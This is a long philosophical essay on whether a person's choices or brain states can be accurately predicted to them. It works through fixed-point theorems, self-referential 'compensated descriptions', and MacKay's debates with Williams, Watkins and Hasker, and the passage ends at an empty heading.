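The predictor could instead announce how likely each act is. The online essay *Fixed points and free will* explores this idea, starting from a remark by the economist Bryan Caplan. He argued that if physics determined his behaviour, someone should be able to tell him what he was about to do, yet it seemed to him that he could always do the opposite. The essay replies that a simple program could do the opposite too. It then considers an agent who acts at random, with a probability that depends on the one announced.

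Let p be the announced probability that Ann will have tea, and q(p) the probability that she has tea after hearing it. If q is continuous, at least one announcement p is accurate, meaning q(p) = p, for the same reason that a two-candidate race has an accurate forecast. If she chooses among three or more drinks, Brouwer's theorem gives the same result.

Suppose Ann likes tea but dislikes being predictable. If someone tells her that she will have tea with probability p, she has it with probability q(p) = 0.96 − 0.6p. If they tell her she is certain to have tea, the probability is only 36%. If they tell her the probability is 60%, it is 60%. This second forecast is accurate and useful, because anyone who then privately bets on tea will win 60% of the time.

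Now suppose she reverses whatever probability she hears, so that q(p) = 1 − p. She never has tea when told it is certain, and always has it when told it is impossible. The fixed point satisfies p = 1 − p, so it is one half. If she hears "50%" on many occasions, she will have tea on about half of them, as predicted. But the prediction is no better than a coin toss for guessing which drink she will have next.

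Scriven had used this rule to argue that an agent could falsify statistical predictions as easily as definite ones. If the predictor says the agent will act in some way r% of the time, the agent does so (100 − r)% of the time. He overlooked that the prediction comes true when r is 50.

Commenters on the essay disagreed about whether announcing 50% counts as a prediction. The announcement can be wrong, because if Ann had tea every time she heard it, she would soon disprove it. But Caplan's challenge was to tell him which act he would perform, and, as one reader objected, replacing the act with a probability changes the thought experiment.

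The escape also depends on Ann's choices being random. If physical laws fully determine what she does, each announcement in given circumstances leads to one particular drink, so q(p) is always 0 or 1. A continuous function cannot jump between 0 and 1, so q is continuous only if she has the same drink whatever she hears. The probability p can still describe how often she has tea across many slightly different occasions, but no value strictly between 0 and 1 is accurate for a single occasion whose every detail is fixed.

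### A response that no probability fits

Even a random agent can escape self-fulfilling predictions if its response to the announced probability jumps. In a reply to a reader, the essay's author describes an agent that chooses the other option whenever the predictor gives one option a probability of at least 75%, and otherwise always makes the same choice. If Ann follows this rule with tea as her default, she has tea whenever the announced probability of tea is below 75%, and coffee otherwise.

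No announcement is accurate. Her actual probability of having tea is always either 0% or 100%, but she has tea if the announcement is 0% and coffee if it is 100%. Even the best announcements, just below 75%, are wrong by more than 25 percentage points.

People may well respond this abruptly to a prediction when a threshold matters to them. Scriven used such a jump in voters' response to criticise Simon's election theorem. The predicted winner changes when a forecast passes 50%, and some voters may care only about who is predicted to win.

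The essay expresses doubt that any physical system can truly jump. For example, engineers treat a transistor as either on or off, but its resistance varies continuously with the voltage. If no physical system can jump, Ann's response near 75% would really be a steep slope. Suppose the probability that she has tea falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the announcement rises from 74.9% to 75.1%. An announcement of about 74.95% would then be accurate.

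Another reader objected that nobody can give a finite machine an exact probability, because writing one down may take infinitely many digits and the machine has to act after reading finitely many. The author replied that an approximate figure is enough, because a continuous response with a little noise added still has a point that is almost fixed. He conceded that the argument would not apply to a true finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states, but said that no real device is one.

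The steeper the response, the closer the announced figure must be to the fixed point. When q(p) = 0.96 − 0.6p, announcing 61% instead of 60% gives a true probability of 59.4%, so the announcement is wrong by 1.6 points. On the steep slope near 75%, the figure would have to be within about 0.002 percentage points of the fixed point for the announcement to be wrong by less than one point.

Written predictions also come in steps. If the slips show only whole percentages, there are 101 possible slips, and a program can read them reliably and follow the 75% rule. An announcement of 74% is wrong by 26 points, and one of 75% is wrong by 75. A blurred figure between "74" and "75" doesn't state any probability, so it gives the agent nothing to believe, even if, as the author could argue, the hardware is still continuous and some such figure would make the machine choose tea about three-quarters of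 the time.

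## Can a description of someone's brain be made accurate by their believing it?

The slip "You will choose tea" is about what Ann will do after reading it. A description of her beliefs is harder to write, because if she believes the description, that belief is one of those it has to describe. MacKay based his argument on such descriptions, and in his 1960 talk he said that a scientist "cannot possibly allow in advance for the effect" of giving someone such a description.

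### The cognitive mechanism

MacKay called the part of the brain that embodies a person's beliefs the cognitive mechanism. Coghill divides it into three components: skills, such as speaking and writing; norms, which cover how a person sets and revises priorities; and maps, which represent the layout of the world.

A map in this sense need not look like a picture or a sentence. MacKay's example was a car that someone has driven up a curved drive into a garage. The front wheels are still turned, so if the car rolls backwards it will roughly follow the curve of the drive. The angle of the wheels represents the curve without describing it explicitly.

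The argument also requires a link between beliefs and the brain. In 1985 MacKay wrote that brain science works on the assumption that if a person is having some experience, something must be true of her nervous system that would otherwise be false. Several different patterns of nerve activity might go with the same experience. The argument requires only that Ann cannot gain a belief without some change in her brain.

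### Why each correction seems to need another

Suppose Ann's cognitive mechanism is in state B, and she comes to believe "I am in state B". That belief was not part of B, so she is now in a new state, B′. If she then believes "I am in state B′", her state changes again, and so on without end. MacKay had this in mind when he wrote in 1954 that he would always be "one jump ahead of the data" behind any prediction offered to him (quoted in Norman, 2004, *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay*). Norman imagines a cerebroscope that displays Ann's beliefs in words while she reads and believes the display. The displayed sentence would have to include that she believed that she believed that she believed, and so could never be completed.

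A simplified Ann makes it easier to see where the trouble comes from. Suppose her only belief is that it is raining, and her alertness is 2 on a scale of 10. A scientist writes:

> Your alertness is 2, and you believe only that it is raining.

If Ann believes this, she has a new belief, and we can suppose that the surprise raises her alertness to 5. The scientist foresees this and writes a corrected version, which says that her alertness is 5 and that she believes both the original version and that it is raining. But if he shows her only the corrected version, she has never seen the original. The corrected version is then wrong to say that she believes the original, and it leaves out her new belief in the corrected version. Further corrections fail in the same way, because each includes her belief in the version before it but not her belief in itself.

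The scientist can avoid this by writing a description that mentions itself:

> Your alertness is 5, and you believe that it is raining, that this description is true, and nothing else.

If Ann reads this description and believes it, it is accurate and needs no further correction. The regress arose because each version described her as she was before she read it.

Self-reference is often harmless, though some readers may suspect a trick because it can produce paradoxes. "This sentence contains five words" refers to itself and is true. Feucht (1999), in *Determinism and the Semidecidability of a Free Choice*, compares MacKay's argument to a paradoxical case, "This statement is false", which is false if true and true if false.

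### Building the compensated description

A description of a real brain has to specify the nerve activity that embodies Ann's belief in the text, so it cannot rely on the words "this description". That activity depends on the whole text, including the part that specifies the activity. The scientist therefore needs to look for a text that correctly specifies the activity that believing it would produce.

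He first chooses what time the description will cover. If Ann reads it at 11:59, it might describe her brain at noon, by which time she will have understood and believed it. For each description x he could give her, he then calculates f(x), the state her brain would be in at noon if she read x and believed it. Finally, he looks for an x that describes exactly that state, so that f(x) = x. This is called a compensated description, because it already allows for the effect of believing it.

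Norman objects that the scientist could never complete such a calculation. To work out the effect of her prediction, his imaginary scientist, Anna, must know its content, so "in order to complete her calculations, she must already have completed them". But Anna doesn't need to know her final answer before she begins. She only has to calculate what would happen if she gave Ann one description or another, which she can do before choosing between them. In the breathing example, the scientist found the figure of 15 by solving x = 10 + x/3, without knowing the answer first.

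The philosopher C. J. F. Williams made a related point in an exchange with MacKay in 1960 and 1961. According to Norman, Williams argued that Ann would be wrong to believe the prediction, but for a causal rather than a logical reason, because the prediction was based on data that included her not knowing about it. If that is the only obstacle, a scientist can hope to avoid it by starting from data in which Ann knows the prediction.

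His success depends on whether f(x) = x has a solution. In *Free will in a mechanistic universe?*, Landsberg and Evans (1970) criticised MacKay with an argument about the brain state of the person whose act is predicted. According to Rummens and Cuypers, Landsberg and Evans described a case where the prediction unavoidably defeats itself, and pointed out that a computer could be contrapredictive too, in which case the equation has no solution.

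Rummens and Cuypers find the references to brain states cumbersome, because the result is simple and applies equally to machines. Their objection is fair for predictions of acts. But the brain state matters for descriptions of beliefs, because an agent who believes what she reads changes her brain state even if she has no wish to defy anyone.

The theorems of 1954 concerned prices and votes, and it is not clear who first applied a fixed-point theorem to brain states.

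### Do brains meet the conditions of the theorem?

Brouwer's theorem, which guarantees an accurate forecast for an election with several candidates, requires a convex, compact set of possible states and a continuous response. MacKay's own account of the brain suggests such a set. He wrote in 1985 that a typical brain cell has a continuously variable probability of firing. If a description gives each cell a probability between 0 and 1, the possible descriptions form a square for two cells, a cube for three, and a higher-dimensional cube for more. All of these are convex and compact.

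Other ways of describing a brain may not have this property. Suppose the description gives only the phase of some regular rhythm, like the position of a hand on a clock face. The possible phases form a circle. If reading a description always leaves the rhythm a quarter of a cycle ahead of the phase described, every description is wrong, because a quarter turn of a circle moves every point on it.

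Continuity is harder to judge. It requires a slightly different description to leave Ann's brain in an only slightly different state. This is plausible if her brain stores what she reads the way the car stores the curve of the drive, where a slightly sharper curve would leave the wheels at a slightly sharper angle. It is less plausible if her brain stores the digits. 0.39 and 0.40 are close in value but share no digit after the decimal point, so the brain activity that records one may look nothing like the activity that records the other.

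Large groups of nerve cells can also change state together, which MacKay compared to a flame spreading through a gas mixture. *Fixed points and free will* would treat such a change as very steep but still continuous. If so, a solution still exists, but a printed description might not come close enough to it to be useful. Where a change of 0.01 can set off a whole group of cells, a description rounded to two decimal places might give a probability near 0 for cells that are almost certain to fire.

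Ann's brain must also have room for the description. In 1960 MacKay put the number of nerve fibres in the body at about 10 billion. A list with a two-digit figure for each would contain 20 billion digits, and at five digits a second Ann would need about 127 years to read it. Even this list would be incomplete by MacKay's later standard, under which the state of a group of cells also includes the probability that one cell will fire given what the others do.

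A shorter description could cover only Ann's beliefs, without specifying her nerve activity. Believing it would still add to those beliefs, so the description would still have to compensate for that change. But it would not be a complete specification of her brain, which is what MacKay's thesis is about.

### How a finite text can describe the system that contains it

It may seem that no brain could hold a complete description of itself, however much room it had. If the description has to include a copy of itself, that copy must include another copy, and the text will never end. Computer programs that print their own text show how to avoid this. A program that simply quoted itself would fail, because the quotation would always be shorter than the program around it. The following instruction succeeds by using the same words twice:

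> Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the whole line again, including the part in quotation marks. A program in the Python language can use the same method:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template for the program. The second fills the gap in the template with a quoted copy of the template, and so prints both lines exactly. The program contains enough information to produce a full copy of itself without containing one.

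The logician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result, known as the recursion theorem. For any calculation that a computer can carry out on a program's text, there is a program that carries out that calculation on its own text. For the self-printing program, that calculation is copying the text.

Suppose a computer can work out, for any text, what state Ann's brain will be in at noon if she reads that text at 11:59 and believes it. By Kleene's theorem, there is then a program that does this calculation for its own text. The scientist gives Ann the program, with a note saying that its output describes her brain at noon. (The calculation can take the note into account too.) If she believes what she has been given, the output is correct. This method doesn't need her response to be continuous, so it avoids Barrow's objection about discrete choices.

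It even works on a contrapredictive Ann, although no slip naming her drink can be accurate. If the program's output implies that she will have coffee, she could defy it by having tea only if she learned the output before choosing. She cannot learn it in time by working through the program step by step, because to print her state at noon, the program has to reproduce everything she does until then, including that work. Nor could she learn the output some other way and defy it, because the program would have accounted for that and printed something else.

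She therefore holds a text that fixes every detail of her state without knowing what those details are. Norman calls a similar attitude an "epistemic blank cheque". Ann believes whatever the scientist predicts, without knowing what it is. He argues that this is the only kind of belief she can rightly have about the predictions, because filling in the cheque would make it invalid. The program is more specific than a blank cheque, since it has only one possible output, but it would not satisfy someone who wanted to be told plainly what they were about to do.

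Kleene's theorem is also compatible with some response functions having no fixed point. A footnote in *Fixed points and free will* explains that in the theory of computation, a "fixed point" is often a program that does the same thing before and after some rule changes it, even if its text is different. For example, the rule "add a line at the end that prints hello" changes the text of every program, so no text is a fixed point. But a program that runs forever without reaching its last line does the same thing with or without the addition.

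None of this shows that a given person's brain could hold an accurate description of itself. The program has to contain, in some form, everything about Ann's brain that affects the result. If the rest of her brain has no regularities that allow a shorter summary, the stored description needs about as much room as the rest of her brain. A computer with plenty of spare memory can easily meet this requirement, but there is no reason to think a brain can.

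### Finding a description that the person will believe

Even if a compensated description exists, the scientist may have no practical way to find it. Brouwer's theorem gives no method. If a description consists of just 100 two-digit figures, there are 10²⁰⁰ possibilities, too many to test one by one, and repeated correction may never settle. Kleene's proof does give a method for writing the program, but it requires another program that correctly calculates how Ann would respond to any text.

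He could also vary the wording, since Ann may react differently to two texts with the same meaning. One reader of *Fixed points and free will* imagined a predictor searching for a sentence that would tell someone what they will do without changing what they do, and suspected that the result would look more like coercion than prediction.

The scientist also needs Ann to believe the description he finds. A solution to f(x) = x is accurate if she believes it, but she may not. Suppose she trusts only descriptions that say she is calm, and reading about her own brain always alarms her. A description that would be accurate if she believed it would have to say she is alarmed, so she would reject it. Feucht argues that anyone making a fully deterministic prediction would have to work out whether she will believe it, whereas a merely compensated prediction is made on the assumption that she will.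 In 1978 the philosopher William Hasker put a prediction of the fuller kind to MacKay, which, Coghill reports, included the prediction that the person would believe it.

According to Coghill, MacKay agreed that a person would be correct to believe one kind of compensated prediction. In this kind, the scientist allows for the effect of telling the person, and arranges matters so that the prediction is true if and only if the person believes it. MacKay's agreement is hard to reconcile with his 1960 statement that the scientist cannot allow for the effect in advance. But he did not think the case damaged his main argument, because the person would not be incorrect to disbelieve the prediction.

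## Is the description true if the person does not believe it?

A compensated description is false if Ann does not believe it. Her belief in the description would be one of the facts about her brain by noon, so a complete description has to include that belief.

The prediction "You will choose tea" may come true even if Ann dismisses it, because she may like tea anyway. This cannot happen with a compensated description x of her whole brain, for which f(x) = x, if every difference in belief corresponds to some difference in the brain, as MacKay assumed. Ann believes x in the state f(x) and does not believe it in the state d(x), so the two states differ and d(x) cannot equal x. Under this assumption, every compensated description of a whole brain is therefore self-fulfilling.

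Norman gives a condensed version of MacKay's argument that needs no super-scientist. A complete description of Ann's beliefs must say whether she believes the description itself. If it says she does, it is false when she doesn't, and if it says she doesn't, it is false when she does. Norman suspects that this version attracted less attention because it resembles paradoxes that logicians already knew. But unlike "This statement is false", a compensated description is true if Ann believes it and false if she doesn't.

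### Rejecting it, having no opinion and never hearing of it

The scientist described the simplified Ann as having an alertness of 5 and only two beliefs, that it is raining and that the description is true. The table shows her possible state at noon in four cases, with invented alertness figures.

| What Ann does | Alertness | Her beliefs | Is the description true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| reads and believes it | 5 | it is raining; the description is true | yes |
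| reads and rejects it | 5 | it is raining; the description is false | no |
| reads it and has no opinion | 4 | it is raining | no |
| never hears of it | 2 | it is raining | no |

When Ann rejects the description, it is right about her alertness and the rain, and wrong only about whether she believes it. In a real brain, however, the description would also be wrong about all the nerve activity that embodies the belief and everything that activity affects. If believing the description would have led Ann to order tea, anyone who used it to predict her order could also be wrong.

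The description is still false if Ann has no opinion about it, because it describes her as convinced. A single d(x) can cover both rejection and indecision when predicting drinks, but not when predicting brain states, because someone who rejects a description has a belief that an undecided person lacks, and neither state matches x. The description is also false if it describes her as fully convinced but she thinks it only 70% likely to be true. If she first accepts it at five past twelve, she is wrong, because she did not yet believe it at noon.

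If Ann never hears of the description, neither f nor d applies, and her brain carries on as it would have anyway. The compensated description is then wrong about both her alertness and her beliefs, and the scientist's first attempt, "Your alertness is 2, and you believe only that it is raining", is correct. A scientist who intends to keep quiet should therefore write a different description from one who intends to show Ann the result, and the two descriptions cannot both be true of her at noon.

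### What the scientist has proved

The scientist can truthfully tell Ann:

> If you read this description and believe it, it will be accurate.

This conditional sentence expresses the equation f(x) = x. The scientist can check it before showing Ann anything, and it is true whether she believes the description, rejects it or never sees it. The description itself is true only if she adopts it.

The conditional is about what would happen if Ann believed the description, so it can be false even if she never does. For example, a description that gave her alertness as 9 would be inaccurate if she believed it, so the same conditional about that description would be false.

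Proving the conditional does not prove the description. A railway timetable may show that Ann will be in Edinburgh by noon if she catches the nine o'clock train. If she stays at home, the timetable is still right, but anyone who expected her in Edinburgh by noon is wrong.

The mistake is easier to make with a description than with a train, because we naturally shorten "accurate if believed" to "accurate". To infer the description from the conditional, the scientist must add the premise that Ann will believe the description. He may have evidence for this premise if he has studied how she responds to such texts, and William Hasker's version of the prediction included it. But the premise is a separate fact about Ann that does not follow from the equation f(x) = x.

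Ann can therefore accept everything the scientist has proved and still reject the description without contradicting herself, and she would be right to do both.

### Valid for the observers, indeterminate for Ann

MacKay's claims about truth mainly concerned predictions that observers keep from the person. Suppose observers secretly study Ann's brain and predict that she will have tea at ten past twelve. They are correct to believe this. Telling her would change the brain state on which they based the prediction, so they would lose their grounds for it. MacKay concluded that the prediction was valid for the observers but logically indeterminate for Ann until she chose.

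According to Coghill, MacKay didn't simply call the prediction false for Ann, because she may still be inclined to have tea after hearing it. MacKay compared his principle to relativity in physics, but he did not mean that any opinion was as good as another. As Norman puts MacKay's point, a third party could consistently hold that Ann and the observers are each right to believe what they do.

C. J. F. Williams objected in *Analysis* in October 1960, nine months after MacKay's paper in *Mind*. He compared the observers' prediction with a sentence such as "Ann is mistaken in thinking that it is raining". Ann cannot consistently believe this while she thinks it is raining, but other people can, and they may be right. If they are, the sentence is simply true, rather than true for them and indeterminate for her. Williams held that a proposition true for anybody is true for everybody, including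 people who cannot express it.

MacKay accepted this principle in *Logical Indeterminacy and Freewill* (1960), his reply in the same volume. According to Norman, MacKay said his argument rested on the converse, that a proposition demonstrably untrue for anybody cannot be called true for everybody. He therefore proposed to keep the word "true" for propositions that hold for everyone, and to call the observers' prediction "valid" for them. Coghill points out that this word was an unfortunate choice, because logicians call a proposition valid when it is true always and everywhere.

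The reply depends on the secret prediction being untrue for Ann, which MacKay had not shown. He had shown that the observers would lose their grounds for the prediction if she came to believe it. Suppose Ann's friends are planning a surprise party. "Ann has no idea there will be a party" is true, and everyone except Ann can believe it. If they told her, it would stop being true. But when she finds out, she has no reason to say it had been true only for her friends.

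MacKay and the scientist both mistakenly treat what would happen if Ann believed a sentence as settling whether the sentence is true now. The scientist concludes that a sentence is true because it would be true if she believed it, while MacKay concludes that a sentence is not simply true because it might not be true if she believed it.

MacKay saw a difference between his case and Williams's. Someone who was mistaken about the rain can later admit that she was at fault, whereas nobody is at fault when Ann cannot share the observers' prediction. This difference is real, but it doesn't support relative truth, because nobody is at fault in the party example either, and the sentence about Ann is still true.

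In a second note, Williams argued that Ann can accept the prediction if it is worded as a conditional. Beforehand, the observers say that she is certain to have tea provided she doesn't hear of the prediction. Once she has heard it, she can say that she would have been certain to have tea if she hadn't heard it. Williams took these to be the same claim made at different times. He also imagined a super-astrologer who worked from the stars instead of from Ann's brain. Telling Ann the prediction would not disturb the astrologer's data, so she could believe it. The example supports his view that the obstacle in MacKay's story is causal, not logical.

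Norman defends MacKay by suggesting that Williams begs the question. If Ann is free, perhaps a statement about her future choice has no truth value until she makes it, and Williams assumes that it has one all along. This is a respectable view about an open future, but it fits badly with MacKay's argument, which grants for the sake of discussion that the present state of Ann's brain already fixes her choice. It would also leave the observers' prediction without a truth value, whoever considered it, so it gives no reason to treat Ann differently from the observers.

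By 1971 MacKay had conceded, in a passage that Coghill quotes, that the person has no reason to deny that distant observers have a prediction they are correct to believe. He added that she would be deluding herself if she thought she could falsify their secret expectations. If Ann can agree to all this, there seems to be little reason to call the prediction "valid for them" rather than "true".

### Watkins's amendment

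The philosopher J. W. N. Watkins agreed with MacKay that a free choice is undetermined, but disliked the idea that a statement could be true for one person and not for another. In 1971 he proposed using tools from the logician Rudolf Carnap to build the relevant circumstances into the prediction. A much simplified version might be: "If nobody tells Ann of this prediction, and other things stay as they are, she will have tea." This is true for Ann as well as for the observers. Telling her makes the condition fail, but it does not make the sentence false.

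MacKay answered that such a sentence understates what the observers know, since they can say outright that Ann will have tea. He added that "however much we encrust P with conditionals", the truth value of the prediction P remains open for the agent until she makes up her mind.

Neither point requires relative truth. The observers can say outright that Ann will have tea, because they also know that nobody will tell her. Adding that fact to Watkins's conditional gives the plain prediction, which is then true without qualification. The conditional doesn't cover the case where Ann has heard it, so she can't learn from it what she will do then.

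Fink finds Watkins's account of such predictions quite convincing, but Coghill thinks that Watkins failed and spent most of his paper on side issues, such as a third party who monitors the experiment and could pass information to the subject. Coghill credits him with partly recognising the role of the conditional. That role is central to a compensated description because the conditional is the part that holds for everyone, whatever Ann does.

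### Must a truth survive being told?

Rummens and Cuypers object to MacKay's notion of truth. On their reading, he counts a prediction as true only if its truth doesn't depend on whether anyone reveals it to the person ("revelation-robust") or on whether the person believes it ("belief-robust"). They reply that what a person does depends on earlier events, including hearing and believing a prediction. They also think that MacKay's standard would leave every statement about a future human action without a truth value, which was what he intended.

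Evans and Landsberg, who published an extension of *Free will in a mechanistic universe?* in 1972, are credited with showing that this inflated notion of truth begs the relevant questions about compatibilism, the view that people can be free even if determinism is true. MacKay wanted to show that even in a determined world there is no settled truth about Ann's choice that she has overlooked. But if "true" already means "true whatever Ann hears or believes", a prediction that depends on her attitude is by definition not true.

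The charge fairly describes MacKay's use of "true" in his reply to Williams. Ordinary statements often fail both requirements. "Ann will get wet on her way home" may depend on whether she hears and believes the weather forecast, but if she gets wet, the statement was true. The charge does not show that robustness is unimportant, however, because MacKay's test for binding requires belief-robustness and makes sense without a special notion of truth.

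MacKay's stricter notion of truth also has a problem with compensated descriptions. Suppose Ann believes one, and every figure in it matches her brain. The description would have been wrong if she had rejected it, so it is not belief-robust and, by the stricter standard, is not true even while she believes it. Yet MacKay agreed that she would be correct to believe it. The ordinary notion, on which a description is true if things are as it describes them, explains why.

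On the ordinary notion of truth, a description the person does not believe is false for everyone. If Ann rejects the description of her brain at noon, the scientist cannot defend it as true from his standpoint, because it says she has a belief that she lacks. Williams's principle, which he used against MacKay, rules out that defence. This result does not depend on determinism. If it is settled at 11:58 that Ann will reject the description, it is false then. If her decision is still open, the description may not yet be true or false, but it is false if noon comes and she does not believe it.

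## If the person would be right to believe it, must they believe it?

Ann would be right to believe a compensated description of her brain, but she does not have to believe it, because she would not be mistaken to reject it. A description x passes MacKay's two-part test only if f(x) = x and d(x) = x, and a short proof shows that no complete description of a person's brain can satisfy both.

### The proof by cases

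Let x be a description of Ann at noon that settles whether she believes x at that time. It can do this without mentioning the belief. For example, it could specify all her nerve activity, which either is or isn't that of someone who believes x. So x implies either that Ann believes x at noon or that she doesn't.

- **x describes Ann as believing x.** If she doesn't believe it, x is wrong about her, so d(x) ≠ x. She would not be incorrect to disbelieve it.
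- **x describes Ann as not believing x.** If she believes it, x is wrong about her, so f(x) ≠ x. She would not be correct to believe it.

In both cases x fails half of the test, so it does not bind her. The proof does not depend on determinism or a continuous response, and the scientist could not get round it with more knowledge or computing power.

Feucht considers the simplest form of both cases, "You will believe this prediction" and "You will not believe this prediction". He supposes that physical laws determine how the person responds, and that the predictor has worked out the response correctly. If the predictor gives Ann the first prediction, she believes it and it is true, but she would still have been right to reject it.

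His account of the other prediction, "You will not believe this prediction", is wrong. He argues that if Ann does not believe it, she in a sense does, because her disbelief fulfills it, and he concludes that its truth value is indeterminate. But people can make a prediction come true without believing it, as a sleeper does with "You will be asleep at midnight". The prediction is true if Ann doesn't believe it and false if she does, so anyone else can believe it and be right, but she can't.

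Feucht calls his result "semidecidability". Logicians call a question semidecidable if a computer can confirm every "yes" in a finite time but may search forever when the answer is "no". Ann's case doesn't require an endless search, since by noon she either believes the prediction or doesn't.

### What the proof assumes

When x describes a brain, the proof needs one assumption, that believing x changes the state x describes. *Behind the eye* (Coghill, 2023) recounts an illustration MacKay often used, an electric sign that spells out a message in light bulbs. The message can't change unless the pattern of bulbs changes, although a few bulbs may fail without changing the message. The proof assumes that beliefs depend on the brain in this way, which philosophers call supervenience.

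Someone who thinks that beliefs belong to a soul, and can change without any change in the brain, may reject the assumption. If that view is right, a complete description of Ann's brain could be accurate whether or not she believed it, and so could bind her. MacKay's argument therefore relies on the close tie between mind and brain that many people see as the threat to free choice.

The trace also has to appear at the time described. If Ann first reads at noon what her brain was doing at 11:58, reading the description cannot make it inaccurate. She would be wrong to reject an accurate description of this kind, so it binds her.

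In a passage that Coghill quotes, MacKay allowed that a description may bind the person as much as it binds an observer, or almost as much, if it is vague enough, concerns events far enough in the future, or is about parts of the brain that believing it would not affect. A vague description, such as "Your brain will weigh more than a kilogram at noon", clearly qualifies. Distance in time is a less reliable reason for an exception. Ann may forget a prediction within a week, but a prediction that she will become a doctor could shape her next ten years.

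### Predictions of acts that do bind

A prediction about an act usually leaves open whether the person believes it. Coghill's example is a hotel breakfast without beans, which he uses only to show that someone can correctly believe a prediction of his own act. But if the diner would also leave out the beans after dismissing the prediction, then d(x) = x as well, and the prediction binds him.

His brain would be in one state if he believed the prediction and in another if he rejected it, yet both states lead to the same breakfast. A prediction of what he will eat can therefore bind him, even though no complete description of his brain can. To get from brain states to acts, MacKay needed the further premise that the act depends on the belief. A self-fulfilling slip meets this condition, so Ann's drink shows whether she believed the slip, and the first case of the proof applies.

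MacKay seems to have left this premise out. As Coghill presents the argument, it relies on the observers losing their grounds for the prediction once they tell Ann. But a prediction can remain true after the evidence for it is out of date. For example, telling Coghill that he won't have beans for breakfast also changes his brain, but the prediction is still true.

Anything people hear changes their brains to some extent. During questions at his 1986 Gifford Lectures in Glasgow, MacKay appealed to the exchange of energy in communication. Coghill thinks this weakened MacKay's case, because a remark about the nice weather involves one too. Coghill replies on MacKay's behalf that telling people what they are about to do has a special effect. Sometimes it does, but the breakfast example shows that it need not affect what they do.

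According to Coghill, MacKay held that telling people a prediction makes the outcome open, even if it doesn't change what they do. This conflicts with MacKay's own test, because if Ann would do the same thing whether or not she believed the prediction, she would be correct to believe it and incorrect to disbelieve it.

In discussing divine predestination, Coghill also assumes that people's beliefs and acts are rationally connected. This is still weaker than the premise MacKay needed, because someone may have excellent reasons for leaving out the beans, and act on them, without his belief in the prediction making any difference.

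People can also reject a prediction and be wrong. Coghill discusses the Gospel story in which Jesus tells Peter that he will deny him within hours. Peter insists that he won't, and then does. When Coghill raised this case after one of the Gifford Lectures, MacKay compared it to a parent encouraging a child by telling her she will win a race. The comparison doesn't fit, because encouragement works by being believed, and Peter didn't believe the prediction. His denial shows that d(x) = x. To know whether the prediction bound him, we would also need to know what he would have done if he had believed it. If he would have stayed out of the courtyard where people questioned him, the prediction was self-defeating.

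### Adding the person's belief to the prediction

William Hasker, who thinks determinism is incompatible with freedom, debated MacKay in three papers in *Christian Scholar's Review* in 1978. Norman gives the fullest account of the exchange. Hasker first proposed that the scientist should keep correcting a prediction for its effect on Ann until the corrections made no significant difference. MacKay dismissed the idea. Norman suggests that MacKay would have said nerve cells fire partly at random, so even a tiny remaining error might matter. Even if the procedure found an exact solution, it would establish only that f(x) = x.

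Hasker next suggested a prediction that includes the person's acceptance of it. The scientist has studied Ann's brain and knows she will believe what he tells her. Hasker said that her disbelief is still logically possible, but only in the sense that her turning into a toad is. He saw no reason to consider either, since neither can actually happen.

MacKay answered that what mattered was whether a prediction's rational basis "would be equally sound whether or not I believed it", and that whether he would believe it was irrelevant. If a prediction includes the claim that he will believe it, its basis is not equally sound in both cases.

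MacKay is right about his test. The test is whether Ann would be mistaken if she rejected the prediction, and we can answer that without supposing that she is likely to reject it. We also don't need to know how she would come to reject it, because in every case the prediction would wrongly describe her as believing it. Turning into a toad is irrelevant because it isn't an attitude she could take towards the prediction.

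Hasker's addition also makes the prediction less likely to bind. If Coghill would leave beans out of his breakfast whether or not he believed the prediction, then "You will have breakfast without beans" binds him. Adding "and you will believe this prediction" means it no longer binds him, because rejecting it makes the added part false. He would still be wrong to reject the first part on its own. Feucht notes that even when a prediction about belief is joined to a true statement, the truth of the whole still depends on the part about belief.

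Hasker could have made a stronger objection by starting from MacKay's 1970 definition of unconditional assent, which depends on what follows from the theory and data a person accepts. Suppose the scientist shows Ann the laws of nature and a scan of her brain from that morning, which together imply that she will read x and believe it by noon. If she accepts both, she is committed to the conclusion that she will believe x. She also knows that x is accurate if she believes it, so she is committed to x. By the 1970 definition, x seems to bind her, even though it fails the two-part test.

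The two definitions give different answers here because whether the premises are true now depends on Ann's attitude. If the laws and the scan imply that she will believe x, then in any situation where she rejects x, either the laws or the scan must be wrong. In that situation she would be right to reject x and to deny that all the premises are true. The data behind an eclipse forecast do not depend in this way on anyone's opinion of the forecast. The dependence means only that someone who rejects x at noon cannot have started the day with exactly that brain under exactly those laws, not that Ann can change what happened in her brain that morning.

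The objection does show that MacKay's two-part test leaves something out, since it covers only whether Ann would be mistaken. If she has checked the scan herself, she has excellent evidence for x, and rejecting it would be unreasonable even though she would turn out to be correct. Betting your savings on a coin toss is similarly unreasonable, even if you win. So if "must she believe it?" means "does the evidence she accepts commit her to it?", the answer can be yes.

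### Can any prediction pass the test?

In his last paper Hasker argued that MacKay's test for freedom was empty. By Hasker's account, MacKay counted people as free if there could be no detailed prediction of their behaviour that they were rationally obliged to accept. To create that obligation, a prediction had to be sound whether or not they believed it. But if the brain is a mechanism, Hasker said, the idea of such a prediction contradicts itself. The claim that no such prediction exists is then a tautology, true whatever the world is like, and only other tautologies follow from it.

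Norman thinks this roughly captures the form of that part of MacKay's argument, but questions whether the claim is a tautology. Coghill suspects that MacKay never fully understood how strong the criticism was.

The test can be informative for predictions in general. An eclipse forecast passes it, and so does an accurate prediction of a breakfast that doesn't depend on whether the prediction is believed. Ann's slip may pass or fail, and we learn something about her by finding out which.

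Hasker's charge is much stronger against complete descriptions of a person's beliefs. No such description can pass, for a reason that has little to do with people. Suppose an office keeps a register of approved documents, and someone submits a document that claims to list everything on the register at noon, including itself. If the clerk approves it, the list may be accurate. If she rejects it, the list is wrong, so she was right to reject it. The proof by cases applies to this document just as it does to Ann's description, but nobody would conclude that the register is free.

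However, the claim about brains assumes that a belief cannot change without a change in the brain. A dualist can deny this without contradicting themselves, so the claim is not quite a tautology, and Norman's doubt is reasonable.

Even a tautology can refute an argument that conflicts with it. MacKay was answering the argument that if physical laws determine my brain processes, a well-informed observer could know my choices in advance, and I feel free only because I am ignorant of the true state of affairs. If this ignorance means lacking a complete description of my present brain that I would be wrong to reject, logic is enough to refute the argument, because no such description exists. But Hasker is right that logic alone cannot show that I am free.

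### Correct to believe, or unable to disbelieve?

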